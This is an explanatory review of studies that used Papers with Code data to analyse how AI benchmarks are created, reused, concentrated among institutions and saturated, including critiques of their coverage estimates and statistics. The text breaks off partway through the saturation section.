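# Academic studies of AI benchmark creation, reuse and saturation based on Papers with Code data

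## What Papers with Code recorded and how much of the field it covered

Papers with Code was a public website, open from 2018 to 2025, that recorded which machine learning papers reported which results on which benchmarks. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples, and a benchmark is a shared test on which researchers compare those programs, usually called models. The site gathered results from thousands of papers in one place, which let researchers study benchmarking quantitatively. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (May 2021) used it to examine the research groups that set records. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined how heavily researchers rely on a few datasets and who made them. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues,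 2022) followed benchmarks from their creation to their abandonment. The findings of all three studies depend on what the site's volunteers and software recorded and what they left out.

### What a benchmark consists of

ImageNet, which dates from 2009, is a large dataset of labelled photographs. It becomes a benchmark when researchers add a task, such as image classification (naming the object in the photograph), and a metric, such as accuracy (the share of test photographs a model labels correctly). Adding a different task to the same photographs makes a different benchmark. Koch and colleagues note that ImageNet began as a dataset for recognising and locating objects, and that researchers now regularly use it to test image generation, which needs its own metric.

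A leaderboard ranks the results that papers have reported on one benchmark. *ORKG-Leaderboards* (Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer, 2023) defines a leaderboard by its task, dataset and metric. The best result up to a given date is the state of the art, or SOTA. Suppose one model reaches 80% accuracy in January, another 78% in March and a third 83% in June. Only the January and June results are records, so the SOTA curve joins those two. If nobody enters the June result on the leaderboard, the curve stays at 80%.

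Koch and colleagues trace benchmarking to government funders who, after the "AI winter" slump of the 1980s, wanted a more accurate measure of what their grants had achieved. Benchmarks appeal to researchers because a single agreed score quickly settles which of two methods did better. But this works only if researchers know the current scores, and often they don't. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers in one subfield, the study of data that form networks. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method had a significantly worse score than another paper had already reported for it. The rates were lower for a family of benchmarks whose maintainers update a leaderboard by hand, though Ritzert found a few recent results missing from that leaderboard.

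### Who filled the site, and what became of it

Coursera names Robert Stojnic as one of the creators of Papers with Code. Within a year, the site held more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, according to a blog post by the TIB, a German national library for science and technology, reproduced on home.social's *#papers-with-code* page. The project joined Facebook AI, now part of Meta, in December 2019, according to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020). Users were assured that it would stay "neutral, open and free".

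Each benchmark result in the database linked a paper, a dataset, a metric and a value, according to Codesota's *The Papers with Code API, and what replaced it* (2026). In the example above, these would be the June paper, ImageNet, accuracy and 83%. Links to code were stored in separate records. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has a copy of these records, with fields for the paper, the address of the code, and whether the code is the official version.

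People and software both supplied the entries. Koch and colleagues explain that anyone could add a task or a result, provided the result was public in a preprint repository, conference proceedings or a journal. Once a person had added a task or dataset, the site's software ran keyword searches on arXiv, the field's main preprint server, to find other papers that used it. The developers also built AxCell, listed on the Papers with Code GitHub page, which extracts tables and results from papers. A leaderboard might therefore mix figures that researchers entered from their own papers, figures that other people copied from a paper, and figures that software extracted.

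The site went offline in July 2025. Codesota, a competing service, writes that Meta shut it down, and the TIB's post adds that users got no notice and were redirected to the project's GitHub repository. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes the loss as not fully recoverable. The losses it lists include the historical benchmark tables, the links between papers and independent code, and the datasets with their benchmarks.

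The Papers with Code site has closed and no longer takes new entries, but its data are still available. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds the site's own data files, which Hugging Face dates to the end of July. They include about 576,000 papers with abstracts, 300,000 links between papers and code, and 15,000 datasets, along with the evaluation tables that held the leaderboards. The TIB had also imported benchmarks from Papers with Code into its own database in 2021. The closure matters even less for the studies discussed here because they used earlier copies of the data. Koch and colleagues downloaded theirs on 16 June 2021, Ott and colleagues used an export of 30 July 2022, and both teams published their cleaned data.

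Hugging Face has revived Papers with Code as a new site under the same name. Niels Rogge (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, reported in May that the site had about 3,000 results after its first week and that more would be added gradually, starting with models that Hugging Face's own software library supports. By November, Ritzert was calling it the best-known leaderboard in machine learning. Its results are a new collection, so its counts do not continue the old series.

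### Why the raw data needed cleaning

Koch and colleagues studied, among other things, how often researchers use a dataset created for a different task. This requires knowing each dataset's original task, but Papers with Code had no task label for some of the most famous datasets, including ImageNet, MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and CelebA (faces of celebrities). The team began with 92,874 dataset usages, counting each paper's use of a dataset as one usage, and only 53% involved labeled datasets. Dropping the rest would have removed nearly half the data, including the datasets that matter most for studying how concentrated dataset use is.

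Two of the authors therefore read the papers that had introduced the most popular unlabelled datasets and assigned the tasks by hand, recording a justification for each. They labelled 45 datasets at first and then extended this to 90, which recovered 33,739 usages. The team dropped the remaining 550 datasets, which accounted for 10.2% of usages, because labelling them would have taken too long. The results were the same with 45 hand-labelled datasets as with 90, which suggests that labelling the rest would not have changed them much.

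The keyword searches could also link a paper to a dataset merely because the dataset's name appeared several times in the text, so a paper that discussed MNIST at length without testing anything on it might be counted as using it. Koch and colleagues discarded usages where the paper and the dataset had no task in common. This filter is sensible but crude, because a paper on image classification can also discuss MNIST without using it. The site's hierarchy of tasks, which volunteers had built, was unreliable as well. In places, following the links upward from a task could lead back to the same task. For its task analyses, the team used only 133 larger, higher-level tasks, where it was more confident that each label corresponded to a real community of researchers.

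To identify record results, Ott and colleagues had to know whether higher or lower values were better for each metric, as with accuracy and error rate respectively. They found that the site used 662 metrics consistently in one direction but recorded another 87, about one in nine, as "higher is better" on some benchmarks and "lower is better" on others. If three successive papers report error rates of 5%, 4% and 3%, and the database treats higher as better, the 5% result holds the record and the benchmark appears not to have improved since. The team resolved the conflicting cases by hand and inverted the "lower is better" results so that every curve would rise with progress.

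Incompatible results on the same leaderboard are harder to catch. Two papers can report accuracy on the same dataset but have tested under different rules. Ritzert, whose own software has safeguards against combining such results, concedes that some may get through and that even humans find compatibility difficult to judge. The volunteers who copied numbers into Papers with Code faced the same difficulty.

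### Two measurements of coverage

Correcting entries by hand does not add those that were never made, so both teams tried to estimate how much was missing. Their estimates seem at first to conflict.

Koch and colleagues searched Papers with Code for every paper that ten leading conferences published between 2015 and 2020, a total of 46,774 according to Microsoft Academic, a bibliographic database. They found 58.9% of the papers, and these had received 89.3% of the citations to the full set. The average paper on the site therefore had nearly six times as many citations as the average paper missing from it. Coverage rose from 38.9% of the papers from 2015 to 68.8% of those from 2020, while the papers on the site had at least 86% of the citations in every year.

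The team concluded that the missing papers were mostly of low impact and unlikely to have introduced widely used datasets. That seems right for the purpose, although being listed on a popular website may itself have brought some papers citations. The check included only papers from the ten conferences, and coverage could be worse elsewhere.

Ott and colleagues estimated what share of record-setting results Papers with Code had captured. They drew 20 datasets at random from the site, ten for language and ten for images, and used Google Scholar to collect the papers that introduced them and every paper citing those, 7,595 in total. They read a random sample of 365 citing papers and found that 14 (3.84%) had reported a result on the relevant dataset that was a record at the time. Applied to the whole pool, that share implies about 291 papers with record results. Papers with Code had record results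 from 95, for an estimated coverage of 32.6%.

The two figures are compatible because 58.9% is an estimate of how many papers had an entry on the site, while one third is an estimate of how many record-setting papers had their records entered. The second estimate is more relevant to anyone drawing SOTA curves. A paper could be listed with its title, abstract and perhaps a link to its code without its results being added to a leaderboard, and Koch and colleagues say that their check does not address such gaps. Their totals suggest how common incomplete entries were. In June 2021 the site held 137,510 papers and linked 60,647 of them (44%) to at least one dataset, though many of the others, such as theoretical papers, may have had no dataset to record.

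The estimate of one-third coverage is also the less certain figure. Ott and colleagues sampled 365 papers to obtain a margin of error of five percentage points, which is reasonable for a share near one half, but the share they found was under 4%, smaller than the margin. The standard 95% interval for 14 papers out of 365 runs from about 2.1% to 6.4%, or roughly 160 to 480 papers with record results in the pool of 7,595. With 95 papers on the site, coverage could be anywhere from about 20% to 59% from sampling error alone.

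It is also unclear which papers the 14 were. Ott and colleagues write that they looked for record results that Papers with Code did not already cover, but their calculation treats the 14 as all the record-setting papers in the sample, including any that the site had. If the 14 were only the missing ones, the 291 papers must be added to the 95, and coverage falls to 95 out of 386, or about one quarter. All 20 datasets also came from the site, so benchmarks that it lacked entirely could not lower the coverage figure. One third is therefore best read as a rough figure that may well be too high.

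Incomplete coverage most affects claims that something did not happen, such as that a benchmark attracted no interest, that its records stopped, or that researchers gave it up, because a result nobody entered looks the same in the database as a result nobody achieved. If each record had a one-in-three chance of being entered, independently of the others, a benchmark with six real records would show two or fewer about two-thirds of the time. Claims about the shape of a SOTA curve or which groups set the most records are nearly as affected. Without the intermediate results, for example, steady progress looks like a sudden jump.

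Trends over time can also mislead, because the rise in coverage from 38.9% to 68.8% would make the number of papers on the site grow by 77% even if the field had published the same number every year. Comparisons of datasets' popularity are more reliable, provided the gaps in coverage are spread evenly across datasets. But volunteers probably neglected obscure datasets more than famous ones, which would make research look more concentrated than it is.

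Claims that a benchmark is nearly solved are the safest to make from incomplete data. If a correctly entered result is close to the highest possible score, the missing papers can only show that someone reached that score earlier or scored higher.

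## Who set the records and whose datasets were used: two studies from 2021

In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) used the leaderboards on Papers with Code to find out what kinds of research group set records. Koch and colleagues counted how often papers used each dataset and ignored the scores.

### Which research groups set records

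Martínez-Plumed and colleagues took 25 popular benchmarks with about 2,000 results and linked each result to the paper it came from. The datasets they cite include ImageNet and others for recorded speech, machine translation and Atari video games. The same four researchers had presented an earlier version, *The Scientometrics of AI Benchmarks* (Barredo, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020), at a workshop. It covered more than twenty benchmarks.

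The team studied groups larger than the author list of a single paper. They called these groups communities and used co-authorship as the starting link between researchers. If Ana and Ben write one paper together, and Ben and Chen write another, all three can belong to the same community even though Ana and Chen have never published together. The team then compared communities by how active they were and by their jumps on the SOTA curve. For example, a community that raises the record from 80% to 83% makes a jump of three percentage points. A community whose result falls short of the record is still active but makes no jump.

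Communities were more likely to set records if they were hybrid (combining universities and companies), if they spanned several institutions, and if they persisted. Ott and colleagues describe the typical record-setters as long-term collaborations between American or Asian universities and large technology companies. *AI research* (2021), a news article about the study from the European Commission's research centre, adds that communities were more likely to succeed if they included a company such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook.

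The reason is harder to establish. Companies may have helped by supplying computing power and engineers, or they may have sought out academics who were already setting records. Persistence also raises the odds of a record by giving a community more attempts, even with no difference in skill. If every result had a one-in-ten chance of being a record, a community with two results would have a 19% chance of setting at least one, and a community with twenty would have an 88% chance.

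Setting a record was also a "watershed", or turning point, in what many community members did. Success may have drawn them further into the competition, or they may have moved on after winning, so the finding doesn't establish that people who set one record go on to set more.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that their results cannot be extrapolated beyond the popular benchmarks they selected. This limit matters because large companies have the most reason to compete where a record will attract attention. Hybrid communities may have no advantage on an obscure benchmark that a university laboratory built for its own field.

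The study also questions whether records are the right thing to reward. As a benchmark becomes more influential, careers and project funding come to depend on it. Very fast progress may then be a sign of overfitting, where models are fitted so closely to one test that the gains don't carry over to other data. The European Commission describes a cycle in which researchers pose a challenge, solve it and replace it with a new one. It gives the study's main conclusion as that a breakthrough should be judged on several dimensions, not only on whether it beats a benchmark. For example, a model that gains a tenth of a point by using ten times the computing power sets a record, but few people would call it a breakthrough. The study's description of what it analysed also moved in this direction, from "breakthroughs" in the workshop abstract to "performance jumps" in the journal abstract.

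### How unevenly researchers use datasets

Koch and colleagues asked whether the researchers working on a task spread their work over many datasets or crowd onto a few. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 when a task community uses all its datasets equally and 1 when a single dataset has all the use. The formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

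where xᵢ is the number of times the community used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of usages per dataset. In words, it takes the difference in usage between every pair of datasets, averages these differences, and divides by twice the average usage.

If a community used four datasets 70, 20, 5 and 5 times, the six pairs of counts differ by 50, 65, 65, 15, 15 and 0, for a total of 210. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the numerator is 420. The average usage is 25, so the denominator is 2 × 4² × 25 = 800, and the Gini coefficient is 420/800 = 0.525.

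The formula gives too low a figure when there are few datasets. Even if one of the four had all 100 usages, it would give only 0.75. Koch and colleagues therefore multiplied each coefficient by n/(n − 1), here 4/3, which raises the maximum to 1 and the example to 0.70. They also left out any task with fewer than ten papers in a given year.

Across the 133 task communities studied, the median Gini coefficient in 2020 was 0.60. For comparison, the paper gives the coefficients for income in the United States (0.41) and in South Africa (0.63), the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. Pooling all the years gave a higher median, 0.72.

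Concentration had also grown. Some of the growth could have come from changes in the communities, since new or small tasks may have few datasets to choose from. The team therefore used a regression model to adjust for each community's size, age and lasting characteristics. For a community of average size and age, the model predicted a rise in concentration of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was smaller in larger communities.

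The trend was weaker in natural language processing, which deals with text. Concentration there stayed almost flat in the team's preferred model. This result is less certain than the others, because whether concentration in language tasks rose or fell depended on how the team specified the model. When they included all 269 of the site's higher-level tasks instead of only the larger half, the difference between language and other tasks was no longer statistically significant.

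Koch and colleagues describe the overall trend as concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets", but the Gini coefficient can also rise when researchers use more datasets. Suppose researchers in the example add four new datasets and use each once. The most popular dataset's share of use falls slightly, from 70% to 67%, and the number of datasets in use doubles to eight. Yet the corrected Gini coefficient rises from 0.70 to 0.82, because more of the datasets are now rarely used. The team found the same trends with a second measure, Pielou evenness, but that measure would also show greater concentration after the four additions. The data do show that use became more unequal, but some of that inequality may have come from new datasets that few researchers adopted, and not from researchers abandoning datasets they had used before.

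*Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) found that the fraction of papers using ImageNet at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, declined slightly over time. The number of papers using it still grew because the conference accepted many more papers overall.

### Borrowed datasets

Many of the datasets a community relies on were built for other tasks. Koch and colleagues call the task a dataset was designed for its "origin task" and the task of a paper that uses it the "destination task". For each community, they calculated the share of papers that used datasets borrowed from other tasks and the share of datasets that researchers had created for the community's own task.

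| Task communities | Papers using borrowed datasets (median) | Datasets created for the task (median) |
|---|---|---|
| All 133 | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methodology (such as transfer learning) | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Natural language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Most datasets are home-made, but most papers use borrowed ones. Both can be true because one column counts datasets and the other counts papers. For example, a community might have five datasets of its own and three borrowed ones, while 60 of its 100 papers use the borrowed three. Researchers do build datasets for their own tasks, but their colleagues often prefer a famous one from elsewhere.

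Image generation is an extreme case. Only 7.49% of papers on the task used a dataset developed for it, and among the most popular datasets, only FFHQ, a collection of faces, was made for image generation.

The median for borrowing rose from about 58% to 69.7% when the team included all 269 higher-level tasks, and from 27.4% to 40% in language processing. The medians for creation barely changed. In every version, language researchers borrowed less than the field as a whole. Koch and colleagues leave the reason open, but suggest that language communities are larger and so better able to support their own datasets, or that text is easier to collect and label than images. Their data offer little support for the first explanation, because they found no statistically significant link between a community's size and how much it borrowed.

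They also could not tell whether borrowing was becoming more common. When they split the data by year, many communities had no relevant papers or datasets in a given year, so the proportion could not be calculated.

Some researchers take an existing collection of photographs and add new labels to suit their task, which can be a sensible way to save money. Others use a borrowed dataset unchanged, which makes it less clear that a good score means progress on the new task. Papers with Code did not distinguish the two practices, so the percentages include both.

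### Whose datasets they were

Koch and colleagues also traced popular datasets to the institutions that introduced them. They matched each dataset's paper to Microsoft Academic and credited all later use to the institution of the paper's last author, who in this field is often the senior researcher. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 usages. In a larger sample with looser rules, which included many links made by software, datasets from nine institutions accounted for more than half. Those nine were, in descending order, Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, the Max Planck institutes, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago.

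The last-author rule is simple to apply, but it gives one institution all the credit for work that several may have shared. It also does not account for funding, so a dataset from a university counts as the university's even if a company or an army paid for it.

The ranking can also depend on very few datasets. Princeton probably comes first because ImageNet's last author, Fei-Fei Li, worked there when the dataset appeared. If use is concentrated on a few datasets, it will also be concentrated on the institutions that made them, even if each made only one. The larger sample is consistent with this: between 2011 and 2020 the Gini coefficient rose from 0.31 to 0.86 across datasets and from 0.38 to 0.80 across institutions, so by the end use was no more concentrated across institutions than across datasets. Notably, the few successful datasets came mostly from rich Western institutions, but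 the count of twelve doesn't show that those institutions repeatedly produced successful datasets.

A more recent study of language-model benchmarks, using different data, also found heavy concentration. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) scored benchmarks by their citations and their popularity on GitHub, then divided each benchmark's score among its authors' institutions. Three of the 424 institutions held nearly half of the total score, and the Gini coefficient was 0.89.

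These figures need caution because the team asked a language model to name each author's institution from each paper's title and year, and did not merge different names for the same institution. The results also conflict. The study puts the leading institution's share at 31%, which alone would contribute 0.096 to the sum of all institutions' squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, but it reports that sum as 0.042. At least one of the two numbers is wrong, and the difference between the 0.89 and Koch's 0.80 is not reliable evidence that concentration has increased.

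### The case against concentration, and the case for it

Koch and colleagues use face recognition to show the risks of relying on a handful of datasets, as researchers on this task did. Earlier audits had found serious racial and gender biases in many of those datasets, and police forces were meanwhile using the technology on the public.

A benchmark can hide such a problem. Suppose 90% of its photographs show people from one group and 10% show people from another. A model that identifies the first group correctly 99% of the time and the second 70% of the time has a high overall accuracy of 96.1%. If the whole community tests on that dataset, or on others with the same imbalance, the failure will not be visible in anyone's overall score. Koch and colleagues measured how much researchers depended on these datasets. They did not measure bias themselves, and rely on other work for evidence of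 the harm.

Face recognition also illustrates their concern about who sets the field's agenda. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the sole funders of four of the eight leading datasets, and those four accounted for about a third of all use. One of them, MS-Celeb-1M, was later withdrawn after a privacy controversy. Koch and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks bring prestige to the institutions behind them, which makes those institutions' next benchmarks more likely to succeed and can let a few powerful organisations steer what everyone else works on. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether this happens. Testing it would take a different kind of study, since their data show whose datasets researchers used but not whether researchers would have chosen other questions if the datasets had come from elsewhere.

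Their other main worry is overfitting. If thousands of papers compete on one dataset, some of the improvement may come from learning its quirks. This worry is reasonable, but the best-known case, ImageNet, is encouraging. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that ImageNet reliably supported improvements in models for nearly a decade despite intense competition. It also describes this success as more an observation in hindsight than a scientific lesson, so the same isn't guaranteed for other datasets.

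Koch and colleagues also give good reasons for concentration. A benchmark is useful for comparing methods only if many researchers use it, because results on different datasets do not show which method is best. When many people work with a benchmark, they are also more likely to find its flaws. And some data, such as anonymised medical records and the logs of self-driving cars, are expensive or hard to get. When a wealthy institution pays to collect and label such data and then shares them, researchers elsewhere can take part in work they could not have afforded to start.

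These arguments justify having a few dominant datasets, but we can't determine from them, or from the Gini coefficient, how few is too few. A community with a coefficient of 0.60 might be sharing an excellent dataset or a badly biased one. To find out, someone has to check case by case what is in the dataset and whether it suits the task.

Building more datasets may not do much to solve the problem. Koch and colleagues published their study in a new track for datasets and benchmarks at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and they praise the track for rewarding this kind of work. But they doubt that such rewards are enough, and call for substantial funding for people at poorer institutions to create high-quality datasets.

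Cebrian and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from a computer simulation in which evaluators usually choose already popular benchmarks and occasionally publish new ones. Concentration collapsed once evaluators had even a one-in-10,000 chance of publishing a new benchmark at each step. But each run lasted 10,000 steps, so that rate would add about one benchmark per run, and one new benchmark can't break up a near-monopoly to the extent they report. The Papers with Code data is better evidence. In that data, most communities had already created most of their own datasets while their papers kept using borrowed ones.

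## Which benchmarks were created, used and abandoned: the 2022 study of 3,765 benchmarks

Koch and colleagues showed that researchers concentrate on a few datasets, but not what happened to the others. Ott and colleagues followed individual benchmarks in computer vision and natural language processing year by year, from the first recorded result to the last, and then compared popular datasets with neglected ones.

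### Sorting the tasks

The team took its task categories from Papers with Code and reworked them by hand. *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes how two experts spent several months sorting the site's tasks under 16 broad headings. A task can belong under more than one heading, so answering questions about an image counts as both vision and language. The experts also merged metric names. Contributors to the site had typed more than 800 different names, in some cases over 60 for a single metric. Without merging, results that belonged on one SOTA curve could have ended up on several.

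The study more than doubled in size between the preprint and the journal version, which used data from 13 months later.

| | Preprint (data to June 2021) | Journal version (data to July 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | 479 | 1,318 |
| Vision benchmarks | 1,209 | 2,447 |
| All benchmarks | 1,688 | 3,765 |
| Tasks | 406 | 947 |
| Benchmarks with results at three or more points in time | 66% | 51% |

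The last row is the study's main evidence that many benchmarks never catch on. But a benchmark with results at fewer than three points in time may have been used by two papers in different years, or may be too new to have a third result. The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks?*, a news report on the preprint, misread the figure when it concluded that the third of benchmarks below that threshold "are not used and therefore useless". The number of benchmarks below the threshold more than tripled between the two versions, from 577 to 1,830. Many of these may have been recent additions, so the drop from 66% to 51% doesn't show that researchers had become less willing to adopt benchmarks.

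Ott and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the database may exaggerate how many benchmarks are little used, though they still think many failed to find wide use. That is plausible, but if the site held only about a third of record results, as they estimate, the true share of little-used benchmarks could be well below 49%.

### The life cycle of a benchmark

The team put every benchmark into one of four classes for each year. A benchmark is "new" in the year of its first result. In each later year, it either has a new record or does not, and a year with no results counts as a year without a record. It is "disbanded" from the year after its last result. Suppose a benchmark has its first result in 2016, new records in 2017 and 2018, a weaker result in 2019 and nothing afterwards. It is new in 2016, has new records for two years, has no new record in 2019 and is disbanded from 2020.

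Researchers had established a few language benchmarks across most tasks before 2015, but these produced few records. Benchmark creation sped up sharply between 2015 and 2018, especially in question answering, information extraction, text classification and summarisation. In 2018 and 2019 it spread to many other tasks. Fewer new benchmarks appeared in 2020, and those mostly tested inference and reasoning, probably because models had become good at easier tasks. From 2019 onwards, many language benchmarks, across different kinds of task, had no new records.

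Vision benchmarks started earlier, with a first wave for image classification and clustering around 2013. Benchmarks for several other tasks followed in 2014, and most of the rest arrived between 2015 and 2019. Researchers kept setting records in image classification well into 2021, even as newer tasks appeared, and kept adding benchmarks for "few-shot" classification, in which a model must learn a category from a handful of examples.

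The number of active benchmarks (those with any new result in a given year) peaked in 2020 at 432 in language and 1,100 in vision. Growth had stalled by then, more so in language.

The preprint, which applied the same method to an earlier copy of the data, also showed fewer new language benchmarks in 2020. This slowdown is probably real, because the journal version's extra year of data should have filled the gap if volunteers had merely been slow to enter that year's benchmarks. The two versions differ on the details of the acceleration. In the preprint, Ott and colleagues dated it to 2016 and found it strongest in translation and language modelling, neither of which is among the four leading tasks in the journal version.

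The count of disbanded benchmarks is the least reliable part of the map. Very few benchmarks were disbanded before 2020, and the number then rose to a peak in 2021. But the team can only tell that a benchmark's results have stopped by looking at later years, and the data end in July 2022, which leaves little later data for 2021. For example, a benchmark with results in the autumns of 2018, 2020 and 2022 would still count as in use in 2019, because the 2020 result is in the data. It would appear to have been disbanded in 2021, because the 2022 result came after the data end.

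Ott and colleagues say that the end date of their data probably explains part of the peak. The preprint supports this explanation, because its data ended a year earlier and its jump in disbanded benchmarks came in 2020. A fairer count would require the same period without new results, say three years, before classing any benchmark as disbanded.

The low count before 2020 also needs a caveat, because the map omits benchmarks with fewer than three results. A benchmark that one paper introduced and nobody else used does not appear on it, so the count shows only that researchers seldom dropped a benchmark once it had a following.

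### How unevenly papers were spread

To compare datasets of the same age, the team counted the papers reporting results on each dataset whose first results appeared in 2018. The top 22% of language datasets had as many papers as the other 78%, or about 3.5 times as many per dataset. Among vision datasets, the top 21% had as many papers as the rest.

Across datasets of all ages, the split was more extreme. The top 10% in language and the top 5% in vision had as many papers as all the others combined, so the average leading vision dataset had 19 times as many papers as the average dataset outside the group. Some of this extra inequality arises because older datasets have had longer to collect papers, so the 2018 figures are better evidence that researchers prefer some datasets to others. Koch and colleagues also found that use is very uneven, but their numbers can't be compared directly with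 these because they measured inequality within each task community.

### What popular datasets had in common

Ott and colleagues then asked what set the popular datasets apart. They compared 20 datasets at the top of the 2018 rankings with 20 at the bottom, half from language and half from vision. The popular datasets had a median of 14 papers, and the unpopular ones had two. The table shows the attributes they tested. A sub-benchmark is one of several tests packaged together, as in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark that has eight. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the attribute had nothing to do with popularity.

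| Attribute | Popular | Unpopular | Reported p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated leaderboard | 35% | 0% | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Number of task types (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Number of sub-benchmarks (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% | 0.024 | 0.072 |
| Number of authors' institutions (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.310 | 0.620 |
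| Launched as part of a competition | 10% | 15% | 0.322 | 0.620 |

Four attributes are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold before correction. But with six independent tests, there is a 26% chance that at least one will pass by luck alone. The last column, which is not in the study, corrects for this with Holm's method. This multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five and so on, and raises any corrected value that would be lower than the one before it to match. Only the leaderboard and the number of task types remain significant. The team had also planned to test whether the dataset's paper appeared in a top conference or journal, but the study's table has no result for this seventh attribute. Correcting for seven tests leaves the same two attributes significant. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings rather than the chance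 of any, would keep all four.

The tests were also one-sided, so they checked for a difference in one direction only. This is defensible if researchers choose the direction in advance, and the team did state its hypotheses. But it expected competitions to help datasets become popular, and they were slightly more common among the unpopular ones. A test in the expected direction would have given a p-value of about 0.68, and the reported 0.322 is the value for the opposite direction. The team seems to have calculated each p-value in the direction of the observed difference. After doubling the p-values to make the tests two-sided and then applying Holm's correction, only the leaderboard result stays below 0.05.

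Comparing extremes is a sensible way to find differences in a small sample, but it exaggerates how much those differences matter for an ordinary dataset. Even among the most popular datasets, 13 of the 20 had no leaderboard of their own.

Popularity alone could also produce the whole difference in the number of tasks. The team counted every task for which researchers had used a dataset, including tasks its creators had never planned, so each additional paper was another chance to add a task. Suppose that the first paper uses a dataset for one task and that each later paper has a 10% chance of adding another. A dataset with 14 papers would then average 2.3 tasks and one with two papers would average 1.1, close to the medians of 2 and 1 in the table.

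This objection applies less to the finding on sub-benchmarks, because creators fix those in advance, but that finding was no longer statistically significant after the correction. A leaderboard may attract researchers or, as the team suggests, may be a sign that the creators took more care over the whole dataset. Similarly, authors at top institutions may build better datasets or may just be better known.

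### What the team recommended

Ott and colleagues advise creators to make benchmarks versatile enough for many tasks, include several sub-benchmarks and set up a leaderboard, preferably on Papers with Code. They also recommend reporting several metrics separately, because researchers may optimise for a single combined score. According to The Decoder, an earlier version of the study called for large teams from many institutions. The journal version, which found no link between the number of institutions and a benchmark's popularity, doesn't repeat this advice.

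The advice on versatility is in tension with Koch and colleagues' concern that a good score on a borrowed dataset may be a poor measure of performance on the new task. A dataset designed for several tasks from the start would avoid some of that problem, but one that researchers later adapt to new tasks would not.

The team's remaining recommendation is to design benchmarks around pressing real needs rather than easily available data. It is based on a separate study, in which the same group compared the available medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they wanted AI to do. Clinicians most urgently wanted help with documentation and administrative work, but no benchmarks existed for these tasks. This recommendation is arguably the most valuable, because a benchmark can be popular without testing anything its eventual users need.

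### The benchmarks that companies chose in 2025

Developers of large AI models now present their results mainly in press releases and blog posts, not in the research papers that Papers with Code drew on. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected by hand every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, most of them companies. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) in only one release.

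These percentages measure something different from the 49% of benchmarks with few results on Papers with Code. Companies choose what to put in an announcement and have an incentive to choose tests on which their models do well. The sample leaves out research papers and model cards (the technical documents that accompany a model), so a benchmark that appears in one announcement may be widely used elsewhere. The sample also covers a single year. 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, and those published late in the year had little time to appear twice.

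Still, the study supports the earlier finding that many AI benchmarks are rarely used. Missing entries could have made benchmarks on Papers with Code look neglected, but they are unlikely to explain a similar pattern in a much smaller collection that three researchers assembled by hand.

AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, was the most frequently used benchmark, but it appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. For someone comparing two new models in 2025, too little overlap in the benchmarks reported was a more immediate problem than too much.

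Koch and colleagues worried about institutional influence, and Baack and colleagues found a more direct form of it. Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 were created wholly or partly by a developer that used them to evaluate its own models. OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had created.

They also found that criticism did little to reduce a benchmark's popularity. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in that year's announcements came after the report.

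## How many benchmarks saturate, measured in 2022 and again in 2026

Even a popular benchmark is of little use for comparing the best models once they all score about the same. Ott and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of this saturation in the shapes of SOTA curves. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined how close together the top scores were. Both studies suggest that saturation is common, but neither reliably estimates how common.

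### Three shapes of SOTA curve

Ott and colleagues describe three patterns. In the first, record scores rise steadily, as they did on ImageNet. In the second, they rise and then stall for a long time, as on UCF101, a collection of short videos of human actions. In the third, they stay flat or nearly flat until a late burst of improvement, as on PROTEINS, where models classify proteins represented as networks.

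The team calls the second pattern "saturation/stagnation" because a plateau can have several causes. The best models may have reached the highest score the benchmark allows (saturation), or progress may have stopped short of that because the technology stalled or researchers lost interest (stagnation). A stagnant benchmark may still be a good test of something models can't do, so it may not need the harder successor that a saturated one does.

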